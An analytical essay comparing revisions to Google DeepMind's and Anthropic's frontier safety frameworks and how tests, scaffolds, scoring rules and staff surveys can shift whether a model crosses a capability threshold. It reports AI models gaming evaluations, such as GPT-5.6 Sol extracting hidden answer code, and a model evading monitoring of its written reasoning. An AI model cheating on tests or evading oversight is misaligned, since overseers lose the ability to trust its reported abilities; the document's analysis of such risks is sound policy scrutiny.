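OpenAI removed the levels below its main thresholds in 2025, whereas Google DeepMind redefined its main thresholds that September and added lower ones the following April. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) calls the main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each level at the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. When it announced version 1.0 on 17 May 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) described the risks as "beyond the reach of present-day models", so it wrote the original definitions when no model was close to meeting them.

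### Four levels across three versions

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had two critical levels for cyberattacks and two for machine-learning research. Google DeepMind (2025) reworded all four in version 2.0, published that February. In September it reworded three of them again and dropped the fourth in version 3.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025).

| Level | May 2024 | February 2025 | September 2025 |
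|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on weakly protected organizations | Capable of "fully automating" opportunistic attacks | Can "drastically reduce the cost" of attacks, for example through full automation | No separate level |
| High-impact cyberattacks | Enables "an amateur" to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks | Cuts the cost by "an order of magnitude or more" | Gives enough uplift for "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
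| Faster AI research | Could speed up algorithmic progress, for example "by 3X" | "Can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially ("e.g. 2x") from 2020–2024 rates | "Has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially from "historical rates" |
| Automated AI research | Could automate the whole process at "a fraction of human labor costs" | Can do so "at a competitive cost" | Can automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI, at about the same cost |

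The February changes mostly made the levels easier to reach. A model that cut the cost of attacking weakly protected organizations by 95 percent but still needed a human operator would not have reached the relevant level in 2024 and probably would now. The same applies to a model that automated research without being cheaper than people.

The 3X threshold applied to the pace of algorithmic progress, while the 2x threshold applies to the pace of AI progress overall, which also depends on computing power. The lower figure is therefore not necessarily another tightening. If algorithms and computing power each supplied half of AI progress, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would double the overall pace, and the two thresholds would be equally hard to reach. If algorithms supplied less than half, the new threshold would be harder to reach.

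### What "sharpened" meant

Flynn and colleagues said in September that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that deserve the strictest governance. For cyberattacks, this meant measuring harm instead of cost.

Suppose an attack costs $1 million and a model reduces that to $100,000. Under version 2.0, the model has reached the critical level. Under version 3.0, Google DeepMind also has to estimate how many more groups would try the attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. If 20 more groups tried each year, one in 20 succeeded and each success did $200 million of damage, the model would add $200 million a year in expected harm. If one in four succeeded, it would add $1 billion. The framework gives no figure for "severe", so either amount could be above or below the threshold.

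The revision probably reduced the number of models that would count, because a tenfold saving is no longer enough and the separate level for attacks on weakly protected organizations is gone. It does more than loosen the threshold, though, because some models could count only under the new wording, such as one that cut costs by a factor of five but made a devastating attack feasible.

Expected harm is closer to what a threshold ought to measure, and Google DeepMind had a reason for the change before it had an awkward result. In version 2.0, it wrote that its levels were deliberately conservative and that it was "not clear" how far they would translate into real harm. But the change makes the levels harder for outsiders to check, because a cost estimate is much easier to verify than a chain of guesses about attackers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025)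 calls the company's own harm estimates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons "highly uncertain".

The company still estimates cost savings. It worked with one or two experts on each of more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, estimating what each phase cost and how much of it AI could automate. It could therefore determine with little extra work whether a model had passed the old tenfold threshold.

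The new wording for faster AI research is harder to defend. Without "can", a model that could double the pace of research doesn't count until someone has used it to speed up research substantially. Google DeepMind also removed the example of 2x and the fixed comparison period. If the rate of progress were 1 from 2020 to 2024, 1.5 in 2025 and 2 in 2026, the 2026 rate would be double the old baseline but only a third faster than the year before. The phrase "historical rates" doesn't specify which comparison to use.

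Google DeepMind does have an argument for looking at actual use. It doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort into automating AI research than it does, so its own progress is good evidence of what its models can do. But it could have used that evidence and kept the word "can". The revision probably hasn't delayed any duty so far, since Gemini 3 Pro, two months later, scored well below even the warning line for these levels.

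The level for full automation is ambiguous. "Any team" could mean every team, which is close to the old wording, or at least one team, a standard a model would meet much sooner.

### An alert that disappeared

Google DeepMind also has alert thresholds meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. In version 1.0, it planned tests that a model would pass before it came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical level. The main text of version 2.0 no longer gives these figures.

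Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro have all set off the cybersecurity alert. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set but solved none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level and said it would continue to apply safeguards as a precaution. It reached the same conclusion about Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to an excerpt from that model's documentation on the website ConductAtlas.

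Deep Think set off the CBRN alert, and Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that the model had reached the critical level. The company says that in such cases it applies safeguards as if the model might have reached it. It later concluded that Deep Think had not. The company then published version 3.0, and under the new definitions Gemini 3 Pro did not even set off the alert.

Gemini 3 Pro doesn't seem to have been worse at biology than Deep Think. It scored significantly higher on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biological research, and about the same on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. The most likely explanation is that the threshold changed. Google DeepMind comes close to saying this when it attributes the result to a framework "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

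Some of the evidence for that recalibration came from outside the company. Expert testers found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved people time and left out details that an untrained person would need. Google DeepMind also considered early results from an external randomized trial in a physical laboratory, although that trial used an earlier Gemini model. The company kept its CBRN safeguards, so the missing alert seems to have changed little in practice. But Google DeepMind didn't report whether Gemini 3 Pro would have set off the old alert.

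The required response to an alert has also weakened. In 2024, Google DeepMind said that if safeguards weren't ready, it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or take other steps such as writing more precise tests. In February 2025 it said only that its response "may involve" such a hold. Version 3.0 doesn't mention a hold after an alert, although a model that reaches a critical level still needs an approved safety case before external release.

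Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April 2026, adds a new option for when a model sets off an alert. It allows the company to respond by "updating the alert threshold" if the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. Earlier versions mentioned adjusting alert thresholds only when fast progress had made the safety margin too small. The new option can be sensible, because a threshold that triggers an alert far too early is badly set. But the company can now move a threshold in response to the result that crossed it, and it decides for itself what counts as distant. In the change log, the company describes this version only as containing "more detail on our risk management process".

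### The tracked levels

In the same version, Google DeepMind introduced Tracked Capability Levels for risks of harm that is "significant" but less than "severe". There are two so far, and neither covers cyberattacks.

A model reaches the CBRN tracked level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of attacks that could do significant harm. The critical level covers the same people and scenarios, but with severe harm. The other tracked level covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to discover and use details of the setting it is running in. A model reaches it if, without extra safeguards, the company can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control.

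| Line | What it indicates | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | A model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment | A closer look and a response plan, which may include moving the alert threshold |
| Tracked level | Risk of significant harm | The company must judge the remaining risk acceptable before external release, and security adequate |
| Critical level | Risk of severe harm | The same judgment supported by a safety case, plus a recommended security level or a finding that other security is adequate |

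An alert threshold is thus a forecast about a critical level, while a tracked level comes with its own requirements. For stealth and situational awareness, these include periodic assessments that also cover risky uses inside Google.

The stealth level is "Instrumental Reasoning Level 1" under a new name, with almost identical wording. The company had listed the old level as critical since February 2025, but version 3.0 called it "illustrative" and attached no rules for accepting the risk. The new level is classed as tracked rather than critical, but it does have such rules, so the company's duty is now stricter.

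Google DeepMind dropped Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 without replacing it. The level applied to models that might undermine human control even while people or software monitored their reasoning. The company noted in the change log that it had merged its misalignment and research categories, but not that it had dropped this level. The change removed no safeguard, because the only response listed for Level 2 was further research. But the company had reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro was below both Level 1 and Level 2, and the framework no longer has a Level 2 for assessing later models.

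That omission matters more for newer models. Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that Google's latest model can often evade monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive to, though doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. This doesn't show that Argon would have reached Level 2, which also required enough stealth and situational awareness to threaten human control.

### Early notice or a softer landing

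The case for tracked levels is strongest for CBRN. Version 3.0 automatically treated a model's severe risk as acceptable if the model hadn't reached a critical level. A model in the range just below a critical level now needs its own assessment and approval. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research group GovAI, calls this good practice and recommends that other companies consider it.

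A tracked level can also make it harder to redefine a critical level quietly. Once a company has announced that a model can contribute to significant harm, readers will expect it to explain how much further a later model would have to go to reach the critical level. If the company then raises the critical level, readers can see the gap between the two levels widen. Google DeepMind also left the wording of its remaining CBRN, cyber, manipulation and research critical levels unchanged in version 3.1, but it raised the recommended security for the misuse levels, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Anthropic's 2024 checkpoint, by contrast, replaced an existing threshold.

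The argument against the warning levels is that they give reviewers a middle category for awkward results. Before April 2026, reviewers who weren't sure whether a model had reached the critical level for CBRN could either clear the model or say they couldn't rule that level out. Now they can also decide that the potential harm is significant but not severe. That sounds cautious, but it lets the company avoid a safety case and a recommended security level. The GovAI analysis points out that the framework doesn't explain the difference between significant and severe harm, which is all that separates the two CBRN levels.

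Which reading is right depends on how Google DeepMind would have classified the models at the tracked level before that level existed. If it would have cleared them, the new level adds scrutiny. If it would have said that it couldn't rule out the critical level, as it first did of Deep Think, the new level covers results that used to trigger the main precautions. Outsiders could judge this if the company gave them the same test results and asked them to apply the September 2025 and April 2026 wordings separately, without telling them which classification it had chosen.

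Comparing several models over time would also help. If the tracked level gives real warning, a later, more capable model should reach the critical level without a change to that level's wording. If scores keep rising but no model gets past the tracked level, while the company keeps raising its alert thresholds, absorption becomes the better explanation.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) makes this kind of comparison easier by assessing Argon against the critical and tracked levels for CBRN in separate sections. It would be easier still if Google published, before testing the next model, examples of results it would consider severe rather than just significant.

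## How tests can move a threshold whose wording stays the same

Google DeepMind changed the wording of its levels, so outsiders can compare the versions. A developer can also change whether a model crosses a threshold without editing the threshold. The result depends on which test is used, how much help the model gets during it, how odd-looking runs are scored, and how much evidence is considered enough. Safety frameworks leave most of these choices open. Developers report them, if at all, in system cards, the documents they publish with new models.

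### Replacing a test that a model has outgrown

A low score on a capability test can show that a model is below a threshold, but a high score is often only weak evidence that the model has crossed it. When a model scores too high for a test to rule out the capability, its developer therefore has a reason to look for a harder test.

Suppose a developer rules out a capability threshold only if a model answers fewer than 12 of 20 test questions correctly, and the model answers 15. The developer then replaces the questions with 20 harder ones and keeps the cutoff at 12, and the model answers five. The developer can now rule out the threshold, although neither the model nor the threshold's wording has changed. Whether this is fair depends on whether a model could fail the harder questions and still do the harm the threshold describes, in which case the new test would clear dangerous models.

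One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work (Anthropic has since reworded it). In February 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated most of the automated tests for this threshold, so they no longer helped to show that a model was below it. One task was to speed up the training of a small language model. An expert's solution made the training four times faster, and Opus 4.6 made it 34 times faster. For a separate set of research tasks, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would show that a model was below the threshold. Opus 4.6 scored 0.61, and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had already scored 0.604.

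The results were mixed. Opus 4.6 missed the line on a task to write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language. It also solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 hard software problems, just under Anthropic's line of 22.5 for its lower "checkpoint". Taken literally, the results showed that the model was below the easier threshold but didn't show that it was below the harder one. The lines depended partly on judgment (the person who designed the research tasks chose 0.6), so a developer that replaces a test also makes that judgment again.

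Anthropic published the scores and said it would probably stop using the tests. It could have written harder ones, much as it had replaced its placeholder tasks in 2024, but it surveyed its staff instead.

Anthropic changed the cutoff on one of its biology tests but kept the test itself. People with PhD-level expertise used the model to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures, up to a maximum of 18. Anthropic had previously said that an average below 4.5 would be an important sign of increasing ability. In the Opus 4.6 system card, it lowered the cutoff to 1.8, which is harder for a model to reach. It explained that, after more analysis and talks with experts, it thought the lower figure better represented the obstacles people face when they turn a protocol into physical work. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, which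 is above both cutoffs, so the change didn't affect the conclusion for that model.

Rough arithmetic supports the new line. Suppose a protocol can go wrong at 18 independent points and any one failure ruins it. With an average of 4.5 failures, each point has a 25 percent chance of failing, and only about 0.6 percent of protocols would have no failures. With an average of 1.8, about 15 percent would have none. A result at the old line would therefore have raised an alarm even though almost no protocol worked. But real mistakes probably cluster in the worst protocols, which leaves more flawless ones at any average. A skilled user could also repair some mistakes. Anthropic didn't include the analysis behind the new figure in the card.

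The change mattered for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, an online summary of that model's system card, reports that people using the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, past the old line but well short of the new one. Anthropic announced the new line before publishing this result and printed the old line beside it, so readers can work out how Mythos Preview would have done under the earlier rule. Outsiders can't tell whether the company had early results from Mythos Preview when it made the change.

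### Drawing out a model's abilities

Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance. Researchers can give the model more time, more attempts or a better scaffold, which is the software that connects a model to tools and organizes its work. A developer that does little of this will get lower scores.

In one of its tests, Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to speed up a kernel, a small program that does the heavy computing inside an AI system. The model's best result was a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software around the model) and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about eight hours to reach 200-fold and about 40 hours to reach 300-fold. So the same model fell just short of a day's expert work or far exceeded a week's, depending on the scaffold. It passed the line Anthropic had set for this test, 100-fold,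 with either scaffold, but it would have passed a line at 300-fold only with the experimental one.

The number of attempts matters too. A model that succeeds in one of every ten attempts averages 10 percent, but has about a 96 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. Anthropic ran each of its automated autonomy tests 30 times and usually reported the best result, which is the cautious choice when trying to rule out a capability.

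Its virology trial was less consistent. The table shows how long each group of participants had.

| Model | Time allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |

Failures fell as the time allowed increased. Opus 4.6 looked worse than the model it replaced, and Anthropic acknowledged that the different test conditions might partly explain this. The conditions probably didn't affect the decision, since 6.6 is far from either threshold, but a developer whose model was near a threshold could avoid crossing it by making the trial a day shorter.

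How much elicitation a test needs depends on the threat. If the worry is that an AI company's own engineers will use a model to automate research, the test should use the best scaffold those engineers can build. For a threat from an untrained person with a chatbot, an elaborate scaffold might overstate the danger, although other people could build one and share it. Either standard can be reasonable, as long as the company chooses it before seeing the scores.

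### Scoring runs in which the model cheats

Models sometimes get the right answer in a way the test forbids. METR (2026) saw this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a human expert would need) at which a model succeeds half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

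The rule for scoring cheating can change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if the tester discards the runs in which it cheated, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success.

The differences for Sol were much larger. The last column below compares METR's estimates with an imagined threshold of 40 hours, which no developer has adopted.

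| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Imagined 40-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Not crossed |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Crossed |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Crossed |

METR doesn't consider any of these values a robust measurement, and the intervals show why. A developer could still report whichever figure it liked while describing the method accurately.

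None of the rules is clearly right. A run in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it can do the task, because a model that has found a shortcut never attempts the task the intended way. Counting cheating as failure therefore tends to understate ability, especially for the models that cheat most. Counting it as success gives the model credit for getting around the test, which is a worrying skill but a different one. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

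METR already had its standard rule when it tested Sol, so nobody could have picked the rule to suit the result. That gives us more reason to believe METR reported the 11.3-hour figure honestly, but it doesn't make the figure more accurate. METR based its conclusion on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend instead. From these it judged that Sol was not far beyond existing models, and so did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

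OpenAI had supplied those other scores, and its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR understood this review to be a check for confidential information and says the review didn't change its conclusions. But METR warned readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and told them not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

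### The survey behind Claude Opus 4.6

A developer lowers the standard of proof when it accepts weaker evidence than before for the same finding. With most of its automated tests saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff to decide that Opus 4.6 had not reached the research threshold. It asked them whether the model could take over an entry-level researcher's job with three months of work on scaffolding and tools.

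Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not said it was unlikely. Several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

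Anthropic had not decided beforehand how many positive answers would count against a rule-out. It said only that it would expect a model at the threshold to get "many" of them, across most or all parts of the company. Five out of 16 is 31 percent, which may or may not be "many". Earlier surveys had also focused on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models, while this one deliberately included other staff. Anthropic argued that heavy users might have work that is unusually easy to automate, which is a fair point for a threshold about research in general. It acknowledged that people who use a model less also know less about what it can do.

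METR's most serious objection to the survey, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had thought there was a 40 percent chance that the model could replace a researcher, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result. A company that has to show a model is clearly below a threshold needs to know whether its staff think the chance is 40 percent or 1 percent. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1 percent, or letting people write in any figure.

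The survey's framing also leaned toward ruling out the higher safety level. The key question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", although the introduction was more balanced and described the survey as an input on "ruling out or in" that level. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more danger, so it could not learn whether any of the other eleven had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction. METR thought a private conversation might also put more pressure on employees than a form does, but it had seen summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

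One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had stated that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold, and METR objected that this counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50 percent, some of them after a follow-up, and one didn't say. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and produced a second version of its review that accounted for the expected changes.

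METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But it said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the original report. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. An uneventful record is better evidence here than for biological attacks, because a model that could replace researchers would be useful every day and many people would want to announce that it could. However, Anthropic didn't have those months of use as evidence when it released the model.

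Anthropic had a say over the publication of METR's review, as OpenAI did with the Sol post. It could have vetoed publication altogether, but it didn't, and it redacted nothing. It had also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if none had appeared. METR wants future agreements to let the company redact parts of a review but not block it.

Anthropic was fairly open about how weak its case was. It published the original 11–3–2 split, called the rule-out "more tenuous than for any previous model", and said the margin to the threshold was unclear. It also had less to gain from a rule-out than this account might suggest. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed ASL-3 security, which it already had, and an argument that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic prepared a sabotage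 risk report for that purpose anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic could release the model under ASL-3 but thought the system for reaching that decision had broken down. He added that every other company's system was worse.

### When doubt led to stricter safeguards

Anthropic had handled a similar doubt differently in May 2025, when its rules required it to show that a model was far enough below each threshold. When it released Claude Opus 4, it said it didn't know whether the model's knowledge of biological and other weapons required ASL-3 protections. It applied them anyway and said it might remove them if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

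A developer that wanted to avoid the ASL-3 safeguards could have cited the test results for Opus 4. In a two-day trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 percent, plus or minus 13 points, compared with 25 percent for those who had only the internet. That is an uplift of 2.53 times, below Anthropic's ASL-3 line of 2.8 times, and all the participants' plans contained critical failures. But a score of 70 percent, well within the margin, would have reached the line. A company could have reported that the model fell short if it needed proof of danger, but the result was too close to the line to rely on as proof of safety.

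The decision was easier because the safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had started work on them before any model required them, in anticipation of models like Opus 4. Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard eight days before the release. Even so, it accepted real drawbacks, including classifiers that use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions.

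Anthropic compared its approach to Opus 4.6 with its 2025 decision on Opus 4, since uncertainty led it to take an extra precaution in both cases. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Anthropic treated Opus 4 as if it might have crossed the threshold but found that Opus 4.6 had not, despite describing a "gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult". Under a rule that requires a model to be far enough below the threshold, an unclear margin should have led to the same treatment as in 2025, even if the practical difference would have been small.

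### The human studies that Claude Opus 5 didn't get

A developer can also avoid an awkward result by not running a test. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, a critic complained online that the company had skipped studies with human participants for lack of time and then concluded too confidently that the model was less dangerous than Claude Mythos 5.

The first part of the complaint doesn't match Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. Anthropic did skip uplift trials and expert testing for biological risks, but it said this was because Opus 5 did not advance the frontier of ability beyond Mythos 5, so expensive studies were unlikely to change its assessment. The card mentions "time-limited evaluations", but this appears to mean tests that give the model a fixed amount of time.

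On most of the automated biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better. On a set of virology questions with images, for example, it scored 0.59 to Mythos 5's 0.56. Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5 was stronger, because Opus 5 tended to lose time on excessive checking and minor details during long projects.

Its detailed example was an experiment that gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle protein and ignore a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its only run. Opus 5 failed in both of its runs, and in one it produced 17 designs after giving up on telling the two proteins apart. But Anthropic had used an early version of Opus 5, and three runs are weak grounds for skipping the studies that could have tested the same claim properly.

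The argument also depends on Mythos 5 being below the threshold for novel weapons, which Anthropic had called "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Suppose a reader is 85 percent confident that Mythos 5 is below the threshold and 85 percent confident that Opus 5 is no more dangerous than Mythos 5. If the two judgments are independent, the reader can be only about 72 percent confident that both are right. Opus 5 could still be below the threshold if one judgment is wrong, but Anthropic would need other evidence to show that.

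A developer can reasonably skip a costly study of a model that is plainly weaker than one already tested. The critic's suggested alternative for cases like this one was a quick human study on a task where Mythos 5 ought to do much better. Anthropic could also have repeated the protein experiment with the finished model.

### When a developer may change a test

A developer has good reason to replace a test if weak and strong models score alike on it, if its answer key turns out to contain errors, or if the task has little to do with the threat. It can usually demonstrate these faults with models it has already released rather than the one awaiting a decision. It should then check that people who could do the dangerous work can pass the new test, because if qualified experts fail it, a model's failure is little evidence that the model lacks the capability. Until the new test is ready, the developer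 has not shown that a model that passes the old one is below the threshold.

Anthropic handled one such change well in the Opus 5 card. It had found two new measures that better distinguished its latest models on a task on designing RNA sequences. It reported them but kept the original measures for its formal comparison with 57 human participants, so that readers could compare the result with those in earlier cards.

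For each of the four choices, a fairly short record would let outsiders check whether a change affected the outcome.

| Choice | Acceptable reason to change it | Record that outsiders need |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The old one no longer separates models, or has a fault that earlier models also reveal | Scores for the same models on both tests, and the date on which the developer set the new line |
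| Elicitation | Likely users have better tools or more time than the test allowed | Scaffold, attempts and time allowed for each model, with at least one older model retested under the new conditions |
| Scoring | The old rule counts something other than the ability in question | The rule in force before testing, and the result under each plausible alternative |
| Standard of proof | The new evidence is at least as good at detecting a dangerous model | The result that would have prevented a rule-out, and all original answers or scores before any follow-up |

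Developers can't publish everything about tests that involve biological weapons, because the questions may be dangerous. But pass lines, time limits, numbers of attempts and scoring rules would be little help to an attacker, and Anthropic has already published many of them.

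## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of what a threshold triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, two weeks after Anthropic admitted that it was struggling to rule out that a model had crossed one of its research thresholds. The policy still lists capability thresholds, but Anthropic no longer promises to hold a model back until it has adequate safeguards.

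Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also has to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for its safety work, and a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the danger from its models and explains why it is going ahead with them.

### The duties at each threshold

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), written for the research group GovAI, compares the new policy with the old one. The table combines that comparison with the text of version 3.0.

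| Threshold in version 3.0 | Required before | Promised now | Only recommended, for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helps expert-backed teams make novel weapons | ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic never clearly defined | ASL-3-strength safeguards over a wider range of uses, plus advice to policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against theft by states |
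| Has the access and ability to sabotage important work | For the nearest older threshold, ASL-3 security and an argued case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of harmful goals | A description of the model, the monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports | A strong argument that models will not carry out catastrophic sabotage |
| Automates or dramatically speeds up research | At least ASL-4 security | Work toward Roadmap goals, and Risk Reports | Strong arguments covering states, insiders and the models themselves |

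Anthropic gave up promises of stronger safeguards that it would have needed later, but, as Williams and Freund stress, it didn't lower any safeguard it already had. The duty at the sabotage threshold is lighter but easier to trigger, since Anthropic has said several of its past models would meet the new definition.

The promises in the last row are weaker than they look. In the policy's table, Anthropic writes that it "will" carry out a list of security and monitoring projects, but elsewhere it calls the Roadmap's goals "not hard commitments". The table also mentions outside review of Risk Reports, but the section on reviews requires this only if a report covers a model at the research threshold and the public version omits information a reader would need to judge the risk.

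Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making a Roadmap goal less ambitious simply because it can't meet the goal, which is a soft promise not to move goalposts. By 2 April, Anthropic had met two of the first goals. One was to launch ambitious security research projects, which is much easier than finishing them. Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

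Version 3.0 also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and no longer mentions cyberattacks, which Anthropic had assessed without setting a threshold. Williams and Freund found no explanation for either change.

### When competitors matter

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that has reached the research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Otherwise, it only has to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard, and only if that would cost no more than it cost the competitor.

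Neither promise applies in a close race where one company is careless. If four competitors have such models, and each independently has a 70 percent chance of being able to make a strong argument, the chance that all four can is 24 percent. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each competitor, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Version 3.0 of the policy reverses the burden of proof. Doubt about a model's abilities previously led to more safeguards, whereas Anthropic now has no duty to delay when there is doubt about competitors.

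The old policy was also conditional, because it had an exception for rivals' behavior. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could weaken if others were careless, but now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if others are careful or if it is clearly ahead.

### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its evidence about dangerous abilities was ambiguous, so it could neither argue strongly that the risk was low nor persuade governments that it was high. Second, politicians had become less interested in regulating AI. Third, the safeguards it would need at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

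On the last point, Anthropic cited a report from RAND, a US research organization, which found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible". This evidence is independent, but it concerns RAND's fifth and highest security level. The security that Anthropic moved from its own duties to its recommendations is roughly RAND's fourth level. Anthropic could have kept the fourth level as a duty and dropped only the fifth.

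It also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledged that this situation hadn't yet arisen.

The argument is about the threat and doesn't depend on any model's score, so it could support a principled revision. But it works only when rivals are close behind. If Anthropic were the first company with a model that could help a team design a novel pathogen, a delay could prevent harm because the team couldn't yet get the same help from a rival. Version 3.0 still wouldn't require a delay unless the model had also reached the research threshold.

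Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defended the change in more personal terms. He led the rewrite at Anthropic and had earlier written the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments. He said the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, and that he knew of no plausible way to have the corresponding security ready by then without slowing development drastically, perhaps for years.

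He said this had begun to affect how the company judged its own models. Staff knew that declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could badly damage Anthropic, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the ability. He didn't think the company had made any unreasonable calls. This account from someone so closely involved is one of the better arguments for the rewrite, because a developer that loses less by admitting a model is dangerous has less reason to hide it.

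The timing is harder to judge. According to a later LessWrong post, Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, the day version 3.0 took effect. Karnofsky said he had been pushing for the change for about a year, which would mean the effort began well before that model was ready. But he and the company both say they wanted to act before a model reached the higher levels. They expected a model to trigger a duty that Anthropic couldn't meet, and they removed the duty before that happened. That comes close to goalpost-moving, although they acted early and explained the change publicly.

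Karnofsky thought that waiting until the last possible moment would have been worse, because other developers would have learned that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He may be right about what they would have learned, but changing a commitment early also gives outsiders less evidence, since they never see whether the company would have kept it.

### Whether the old promise constrained anything

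The strongest objection is that a policy is not a commitment if it can be dropped when it becomes hard to keep. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter argued that Anthropic had not committed to pausing if it could change the commitment at any time. On this view, whether Anthropic paused ultimately depended on whether its leaders thought a pause was a good idea. The same discussion includes a complaint that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

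According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk who doesn't work at Anthropic, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. He asked people to remember that he had been right to call it empty, and a reader asked where he had said so beforehand. At least one other person had expressed doubts before version 3.0, arguing in a comment on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit* that the policy didn't strictly require a pause and that Anthropic probably wouldn't pause anyway.

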